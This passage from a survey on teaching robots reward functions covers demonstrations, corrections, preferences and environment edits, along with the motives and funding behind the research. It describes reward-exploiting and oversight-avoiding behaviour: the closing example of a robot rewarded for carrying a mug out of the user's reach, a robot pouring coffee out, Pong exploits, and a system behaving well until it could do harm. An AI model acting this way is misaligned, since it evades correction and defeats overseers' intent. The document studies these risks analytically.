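The methods so far mostly assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) trains neural networks that don't need those features specified. For every demonstration or correction, the program generates slightly distorted copies of the person's motion and trains the networks to score the original higher. It trains them the same way on rankings of the robot's own trajectories. A planner then finds the best path directly, so the robot doesn't have to practise by trial and error.

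Mehta and Losey first gave their reward learner six pieces of feedback from simulated users who wanted a robot to carry coffee near a table or around a laptop. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences taught it more than six of one kind or three each of two kinds (p < 0.05). Corrections were the most useful single kind. The robot updated its reward after each correction, so the next one could address what the robot still got wrong, whereas the demonstrations all came at once.

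Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm one of three tasks, five people per task. Each person used the mixed method and three others, with six interactions each time. The mixed method had lower regret than two of the others on all three tasks. The third method imitates the person's motions, and the mixed method clearly outperformed it on only one task. Participants rated the mixed method the best learner, but not significantly easier to teach. They showed no clear preference for giving several types of feedback over repeating one. Because the other methods used different learning algorithms as well as different feedback, the study can't show how much mixing feedback types contributed.

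Further simulations tested the effect of missing features. A robot using Palan and colleagues' approach learned better than Mehta and Losey's when it had all three relevant features. When it lacked one, its performance got worse as the user answered more questions, because it attributed every answer to the two features it had.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

The user can also give feedback by changing the robot's surroundings. In Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, the robot replays the same motion while the user moves objects until the motion is acceptable. Pushing the arm changes its height, posture and path length at once. Moving an object changes none of them, so the object's position must be the reason the motion became acceptable.

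Suppose the robot has weights of (0, −1) and is replaying path B, with features (1, 1). The user slides the laptop two units farther away, and the path's features become (3, 1). If the robot used the update rule from the 2017 study of pushes, with a step size of 1, it would calculate

(0, −1) + (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, −1)

These weights match the user's true weights exactly by luck, but the robot could not have learned anything false about height, because moving the laptop doesn't raise or lower the mug.

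Edits can also express preferences that don't concern the robot's motion. Someone who wants cups kept away from laptops can separate the two on the table, but pushing an empty gripper wouldn't convey this. In a virtual scene, the user could swap a full cup for an empty one to show that the preference depends on the liquid.

Ngui and colleagues extend the feature traces of Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues by letting the user move an object instead of the robot. In the most revealing test, a harmless cup stood next to the laptop. After traces in which the robot moved away, every network learned to avoid the area around both objects. After traces in which only the laptop moved, a network given hand-designed measurements of each object's position relative to the gripper learned to avoid the laptop and ignore the cup. Two networks that had to learn such relations learned to avoid too wide an area.

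A third test, which used robot movements rather than edits, taught the robot to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The networks that worked out their own relations did best with the closed cup. None of the tests taught a preference about two objects on the table, so the claim about cups and laptops is still untested. The researchers also made all the traces themselves and have left a user study for later. That study should check whether robots can recognise an edit as feedback, since people also move laptops to use them.

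### Gaits that the wearer can feel

People who compare clips only see a motion, but someone wearing a powered exoskeleton also feels it. Bıyık and colleagues cite two projects that used comparisons to adjust an exoskeleton's gait, by Maegan Tucker and colleagues in 2020 and Kejun Li and colleagues in 2021. Wearers walked with different gaits and said which they preferred. In the 2020 project, wearers could also suggest changes, such as a longer step, a form of coactive feedback.

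This is a more demanding test than a driving simulator because the gait directly affects the wearer, who can notice discomfort that wouldn't show on a screen. Each comparison also takes more effort. The wearer has to walk with one gait, remember how it felt, and then try the other, so fatigue could affect later answers. Suggestions are especially useful here because they indicate which way to change the gait, and may spare the wearer from trying several bad ones.

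### What ten or fifteen participants can show

The studies described here that compared kinds of feedback were small, and most recruited around universities. Basu and colleagues' participants were students, Mehta and Losey's averaged 25 years old, and six of Palan and colleagues' 15 had experience in robotics. An older person with unsteady hands might find guiding a robot arm much harder than these participants did, and might also answer comparisons less reliably.

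Each participant usually tried every method, so even a small group can reveal a large difference. If ten people each name a favourite, at least nine must pick the same one for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level in a simple test. The 74% preference in Basu and colleagues' study came from 100 choices made by only ten people.

Palan, Wilde, Mehta and their colleagues all asked participants about ease, and participants in these studies did not find the method that learned better significantly easier. The benefit was a better reward function for a given number of interactions. These results don't show that the methods are equally easy, because a study with fifteen participants could easily miss a moderate difference.

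None of these studies gave each kind of feedback equal time, so they can't show which kind teaches most per minute. Palan and colleagues chose numbers of demonstrations and comparisons that worked equally well in simulation, while the others matched the number of questions or interactions. The best-supported advice is to start with one demonstration if the user can give a reasonable one, then ask for comparisons that are easy to make, and also ask which feature mattered if the features have names.

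### When people don't choose as the model assumes

That advice and the calculations behind it rely on the noisily rational model, which treats mistakes as random, but some mistakes are systematic. Bıyık and colleagues cite evidence that people facing risk can be consistently too cautious or too bold. Mehta and Losey give the example of a teacher who can't reach across a table, so every demonstration stops short of the goal. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with the wrong model of its user could learn a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

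Some modeling errors hurt learning more than others. Misjudging how careful people are seems to do fairly little harm. Basu and colleagues fixed their program's assumption about the accuracy of feature answers, then simulated users who ranged from perfect to completely random. At worst, the program did about as well as it would have with comparisons alone. Wilde and colleagues' pilot users placed the slider much less precisely than their simulated users, with a typical error of 0.35 instead of 0.1, but the slider still improved predictions.

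Being wrong about which options the user had can do far more harm. *Introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* describes the problem as a gap between the choices a person considered and the choices the robot thinks they considered. Suppose the mug's user would have liked path C but can't reach that far, so they demonstrate the lower path instead. A robot that knows this assigns a probability of 58% to the two sets of weights that value distance from the laptop, and its best guess is the true weights. A robot that thinks C was available concludes that the user had a reason to reject it, and assigns 87% to the two sets of weights that ignore the laptop. More demonstrations from the same chair would only make it more confident in this wrong conclusion.

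A more realistic model of the user can perform worse than a simpler one. Basu and colleagues found that letting simulated users skip feature questions they were unsure about helped the robot learn. In an example with one true reward function, the probability the robot assigned to weights close to the true ones rose from 0.6 to at least 0.8. When the program also accounted for skipping when choosing its questions, that probability fell to 0.23. The researchers suspected that volume removal worked badly with the more detailed model.

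Jeon and colleagues defend the noisily rational model by arguing that it assumes as little as possible beyond what the robot knows. Suppose the robot knows only how much reward a person loses on average by choosing imperfectly. The noisily rational distribution has the highest entropy of all probability distributions with that average loss, so it assumes nothing else about the person's choices. For a user choosing between A and B, a coefficient of 1 corresponds to an average loss of 0.14 points.

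This is a good reason to start with the model when nothing else is known about the user, but it becomes a weak one once there is evidence of a consistent bias, because the robot then has more information than the average loss. The derivation also takes the set of options as given, so it does not prevent the mistake about C.

A more practical answer is to combine kinds of feedback that fail in different ways. A teacher who can't reach across the table can still watch two trajectories and say which is better. If the teacher's demonstrations stop short but the comparisons favour going all the way, the robot has a reason to rely more on the comparisons. The basic formalism multiplies the probabilities from each kind of feedback, which would average the bias into the result. Mehta and Losey propose a robot that would work out which kinds of feedback are biased while it learns, but they haven't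 built one.

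## Usability, physical safety and catastrophic risk as motives

Two accounts of why researchers developed these methods are plausible. In one, roboticists wanted ordinary people to be able to teach robots, and Christiano and colleagues separately reached a similar method because they worried that powerful AI systems might pursue goals nobody intended. In the other, the two groups shared people, money and ideas, so robotics and AI safety were never very clearly separated.

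The dates support separate origins for this robotics research and for work on catastrophic AI risk. Akrour's group was thinking about robot swarms in 2011, Shivaswamy and Joachims about web search in 2012, and Jain's first paper on robot arms followed in 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the risks of AI more capable than people, in 2014. In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues) listed research problems on accidents in machine learning. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) received its founding grant that August. Some people had worried about machines with the wrong goals decades earlier, but the early robotics papers show no sign of their influence.

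The case for shared origins is strongest at the University of California, Berkeley. Anca Dragan, who taught there, co-wrote the 2017 papers on active queries and physical corrections. She had also co-written the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework to which Christiano and colleagues linked their own method. Christiano was also at Berkeley when *Concrete Problems* came out. The Open Philanthropy Project, a funder concerned with catastrophic risk, helped pay for the paper on physical corrections.

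### Homes, checkouts and cars

Jain and colleagues, at Cornell, begin by observing that robot arms had succeeded mainly in factories, where they repeat the same motions. A programmer can't anticipate what people will want from a robot in a home or at a checkout without knowing where it will work. Their safety concerns are everyday ones, such as keeping a knife away from a customer, and their argument doesn't involve misaligned AI. They thought 5.5 minutes of teaching per task was acceptable for most applications, and hoped that better interfaces would shorten it.

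The Cornell papers cite Wilson and colleagues' 2012 paper on comparing snippets, which Christiano and colleagues later followed closely in the OpenAI work. This shared source could explain similarities between the Cornell and OpenAI methods even if the two groups never talked to each other.

A third motive, in Sadigh's thesis, is physical safety. Sadigh wanted mathematically proven guarantees for robots and cars that share space with people. A car that relies on an inaccurate model of other drivers can hurt someone, so learning what people want is part of making the car safe. The thesis's sample question asks which of two trajectories is safer.

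Besides learning from comparisons, the thesis analyses whether the whole system stays safe when the learned reward function is somewhat wrong. Its second half covers the design of controllers that must satisfy formally written rules. If no controller can satisfy them, the program diagnoses the failure, transfers control to a person and suggests changes to the rules. For example, a rule might require the mug to stay at a distance of at least 2 from the laptop. That rule would forbid path B, which has a distance of 1, even if the robot had the wrong weights, (0, −1).

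The conference paper instead emphasises usability. In it, Sadigh and colleagues argue that people find it hard to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or to put a number on how good one is. The thesis also calls its test with people a "Usability Study", but the heading is weak evidence of a usability motive, because participants rated how the car drove and not how easy it was to teach.

The funding fits the thesis better than the heading does. A project library lists Sadigh and colleagues' paper under a National Science Foundation award number. The award supported *VeHICaL*, a five-year project that began in September 2016 under Sanjit Seshia, one of Sadigh's two supervisors (Seshia, 2018). The project aimed to design controls and interfaces with provable guarantees, using semi-autonomous vehicles as the test case, according to its Caltech page.

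### A mug paper with a safety funder

Bajcsy and colleagues open with the example of a robot carrying someone's coffee mug so high that it would break if it fell. They wanted the robot to do the task better and the person to push less, and their study measured both. A reader can find these goals worthwhile without having an opinion about superintelligence. But they thank the Open Philanthropy Project, and CHAI announced the paper as the work of one of its co-principal investigators, in *Anca Dragan Publishes "Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction"* (2017).

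Open Philanthropy (2016) gave CHAI a founding grant of $5,555,550 over five years. It wanted to establish AI safety as an academic field and make it easier for researchers to enter. It also wanted to support the centre's leader, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom it considered more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic. Dragan was one of the co-principal investigators.

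In October 2017, the funder recommended another $1,450,016 for a four-year project by Dragan and Sergey Levine, who works on robot learning. Each would spend about a fifth of their time on it, and four graduate students would help. The project would start by studying how misspecified objectives lead robots to behave undesirably, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* (2017). One aim was again to draw leading researchers and their students into the field.

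Bajcsy and colleagues don't say which award helped them, but it was probably the 2016 one. Levine and Dragan's application for the 2017 award, *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety*, lists the Bajcsy paper as already under review, so that award can't have prompted the research.

The application also divides Dragan's work into AI safety, which it describes as theoretical problems for future agents, and human-robot interaction, which covers the practical problems of present robots. Dragan put cooperative inverse reinforcement learning under AI safety and the paper on pushes under human-robot interaction. This is the best single piece of evidence about that paper's motive, because Dragan was applying to a safety funder and had every reason to present the work as safety research.

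Levine and Dragan's proposed research makes the division less sharp. They planned to let real robots keep learning with fixed reward functions and see whether the robots found ways around human oversight. People would stop the robots or guide them by hand, and the researchers would record which pushes, gestures and instructions newcomers tried. In another possible test, a mobile robot would have to deliver a container of liquid when emptying it first would make the trip easier. Similarly, in the mug example, a robot with a badly written reward function could protect the laptop by pouring out the coffee before setting off.

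Asked about catastrophic risks in *Anca Dragan Interview* (Conn, 2017), Dragan answered with a more immediate risk, that machines behave in surprising ways because people are bad at specifying objectives. Dragan also called for AI systems that are uncertain about their objectives and treat human input as observations about what people really want. Ten months later, Bajcsy and colleagues described people's pushes on a robot in almost the same terms, without mentioning value alignment.

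Dragan told Conn that this problem had already appeared in robotics, where researchers had defined how robots should move and learn without taking people into account. So in Dragan's case, ideas may have passed from robotics to AI safety at least as much as the other way.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines value alignment as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on preferences that only the person knows. At each step, both see the state of the world, act, and observe each other's actions. The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach the robot these preferences and the robot a reason to learn them.

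Good teaching can differ from doing the task well. In an example from the paper, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person makes two items first, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If a paperclip is worth 0.48 to the person and a staple 0.52, someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.04. A robot that interprets this as the person's best choice learns only that staples are worth more. If it initially considered every split of value between the two equally likely, it would now estimate a staple's value at 0.75 and make 90 staples, which are worth 46.8 to the person.

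If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that they are equally valuable. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person has given up 0.04 to gain 3.2.

A user who knows that a robot arm is learning might teach in a similar way, by pushing the mug farther from the laptop than necessary. The 2017 update rule for pushes would treat the full push as a measure of what the user wants. Suppose the robot has weights of (0, −1) on distance and height, and an exaggerated push changes path B's features from (1, 1) to (4, 1). With a step size of 1, the new weights are (3, −1). The robot will then accept three extra units of height for one more unit of distance, although the user would accept only two. A robot that played the cooperative game would allow for the exaggeration.

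The game is hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced it to a partially observable Markov decision process, the kind of problem Bajcsy and colleagues later used for pushes, but the number of actions to consider was still enormous. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) reduced the complexity by an exponential factor and removed the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. The simulated person still taught in the larger problems this made solvable, and the robot interpreted the person's actions as teaching.

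The 2016 paper gives two motives in a single sentence. A solution would matter for humanity's long-term relationship with AI, a point for which the paper cites Bostrom, and in the short term would help with designing usable systems such as self-driving cars and personal assistants.

Christiano and colleagues write that their work could be seen as an instance of this game in which the person's only possible move is to state a preference. This shows that they knew the Berkeley paper, but it is weak evidence that the paper shaped their method, because the game is general enough to cover most of the methods in this field. It covers Jain's, where the user's move is a correction, and Bajcsy's, where it is a push. Christiano and colleagues also left out the game's most distinctive feature, since they did not model raters as choosing their answers strategically in order to teach.

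### What Christiano and colleagues wanted

Only two sentences in the 2017 paper's introduction are about misaligned AI. In them, Christiano and colleagues cite Bostrom, an article by Russell and *Concrete Problems*, and say that communicating people's actual objectives to AI systems would be a significant step towards addressing the concern. Most of the introduction is about practical matters, such as teaching by non-experts and the cost of their time. The paper's last sentence expresses the hope that powerful systems will serve complex human values. From the text alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that the main aim was to apply reinforcement learning to more tasks.

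Christiano has since given a fuller explanation, which removes most of the doubt about at least one author's motives. By 2015, Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people to judge a system's actions and train it to act in ways they rated highly. Christiano also expected problems with simple versions of this, because people can't always judge an action's consequences and an AI system might behave well until it could do serious harm. The more elaborate remedies that interested Christiano also relied on expensive human judgements. Most machine-learning researchers Christiano spoke to thought training on such judgements was impractical, and the 2017 project was an attempt to show that it was practical.

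Jain and colleagues wanted a robot to need little feedback so that it would be pleasant to own, whereas Christiano saw this as a condition for getting other researchers interested in the harder safety problems. Persuasion was also part of the reason for using human raters. Christiano had considered using only answers generated by a program, but Dario Amodei, a co-author and his manager, argued that real people would make a more convincing case.

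Christiano gave this account years later, while defending the research against critics, so it may make the decisions seem neater than they were. But it fits the earlier record. Christiano and Amodei had both co-written *Concrete Problems*, which defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design.

Amodei seems to have come to the subject through a concern about reliability, which is closer to Sadigh's motive than to Bostrom's. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute (2016), Amodei recalled noticing that a speech recogniser could be almost as good as a person and still be brittle.

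The critics shared Christiano's concern about catastrophe, but argued that training AI on human preferences had brought the danger closer by making AI more useful and profitable. Christiano replied that others would soon have done the same work, and guessed that his own contribution had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

### What money, citations and jobs can prove

| Work | Main setting | Outside funders |
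|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Homes and grocery checkouts | Army Research Office, Microsoft, National Science Foundation |
| Sadigh and colleagues | Driving | National Science Foundation, according to the project library |
| Bajcsy and colleagues | A robot arm working next to a person | National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy Project, Air Force Office of Scientific Research |
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robots and Atari games | None named; the paper thanks OpenAI and DeepMind for their support |

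Funding is poor evidence of what authors wanted, because an acknowledgement proves only that a funder was willing to support the work or the people doing it. Jain acknowledged Army funding for research on robots that handle groceries. Russell received about $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency, though he is clearly concerned about AI risk. Open Philanthropy's 2017 award left Levine and Dragan free to change their focus, so acknowledging it in a paper would reveal little about why they had chosen that topic.

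The funder also understood risk broadly. Dewey, the investigator for the Levine and Dragan award, described misalignment risks in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) as concerning whether AI systems will reliably do what people want. That definition covers even minor misalignment, such as a robot arm carrying coffee over a laptop.

Citations are better evidence because they show which work the authors knew about, but a missing citation is only weak evidence that they didn't know about a work. Bajcsy and colleagues cite Jain's work but not the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which their co-author Dragan had co-written only a year earlier. Christiano and colleagues may likewise have known Jain's work without citing it.

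The groups also used tools by the same researcher. John Schulman helped develop both the optimiser that Bajcsy's robot used to replan its path and the reinforcement learning algorithm that Christiano's simulated robots used to learn. He also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. This overlap makes it hard to believe that the groups worked in complete isolation, though it isn't evidence of their motives.

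Christiano, Dragan and Sadigh were all at Berkeley in 2016 and could have exchanged ideas, but no published record shows that they discussed this research. *Inverse Reward Design*, a joint paper by Russell, Dragan, other Berkeley researchers and an author from OpenAI, is firmer evidence of contact between the two institutions. The paper, announced by CHAI (2017), starts from the problem that designers write reward functions with particular situations in mind, and robots then meet new ones. It appeared about six months after the 2017 preferences paper, so it doesn't show where that paper's ideas came from.

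### Where the authors went next

Christiano soon moved from simulated robots to language models, which seemed the most important place to study alignment. A prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to expand. A team under Geoffrey Irving completed OpenAI's first such project in 2019. Christiano then ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team and, according to Filan (2021), was later a researcher at the Alignment Research Center. Jan Leike, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, took over the OpenAI team.

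Sadigh moved to Stanford and continued to work on robots. Her 2020 paper with Bıyık and colleagues is still motivated by the difficulty of writing down everything a robot should do. Pieter Abbeel, who co-wrote the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, later co-wrote *PEBBLE*, which reduced the number of comparisons the 2017 method needed.

Dragan's career joins the two fields most directly. The research organisation FAR.AI's profile, *Anca Dragan*, lists Dragan as director of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and associate professor at Berkeley. In a July 2025 conference talk, *What to optimize for*, Dragan described moving from robot arms through self-driving cars to Google's Gemini models, with a constant interest in what a machine should optimise. Dragan said this had seemed a deeper question than how to optimise it since graduate school. The 2017 interview already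 contains the same idea, which supports this account, although people tend to see more continuity in their careers in hindsight than they did at the time.

Open Philanthropy continued to support this work at Berkeley, renewing CHAI's funding in 2021 with $11,955,246 over five years. In February 2025 it recommended $775,000 for Dragan's laboratory, which studies how AI agents can work with and around people. It classifies this grant under potential risks from advanced AI (*UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*, 2025).

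### Whether the motives changed the methods

The researchers' motives had little visible effect on the mathematics. Jain's and Bajcsy's robots use almost the same update rule, although only Bajcsy's group had a funder focused on safety. Christiano and colleagues took their basic approach from Akrour's group, which had started with swarms of cheap robots. The largest technical difference, between a weighted sum of features and a neural network, is explained more simply by the tasks. A household arm already has a planner and a short list of relevant objects, while an Atari game provides only pixels. Christiano's interest in very general AI systems was another reason to avoid hand-made features, but a laboratory that specialised in deep reinforcement learning would probably have used a neural network anyway.

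Researchers' motives influenced which failures they looked for. When Christiano and colleagues reported endless rallies in Pong, they cited *Concrete Problems* on how a program can exploit an incomplete reward function. Sadigh, who was concerned with collisions, studied how wrong a learned reward function could be before the system became unsafe. Jain's and Bajcsy's user studies recorded time, effort and satisfaction, measures that would not reveal either problem.

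In Bajcsy and colleagues' formula, the robot's reward includes a penalty of λ times the squared size of the user's push, because pushing is tiring. The penalty discourages motions that make the user work, but it can also reward the robot for avoiding correction. Suppose the robot can carry a mug along two otherwise equally good routes, but the user can reach the arm on only one of them and would push there with a force of 2. With λ = 1, the route within reach scores 4 points lower, so the robot gets a higher reward for carrying the mug where nobody can correct it.

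A robot that planned far enough ahead would also consider what it could learn from the push, which might outweigh the penalty. Bajcsy and colleagues' robot doesn't make this trade-off, because it plans its path using only the task part of the formula. The penalty is sensible for a designer who cares about comfort. In a more capable robot that planned with the whole formula, the penalty could become a reason to avoid human oversight, the kind of behaviour Levine and Dragan proposed to look for.
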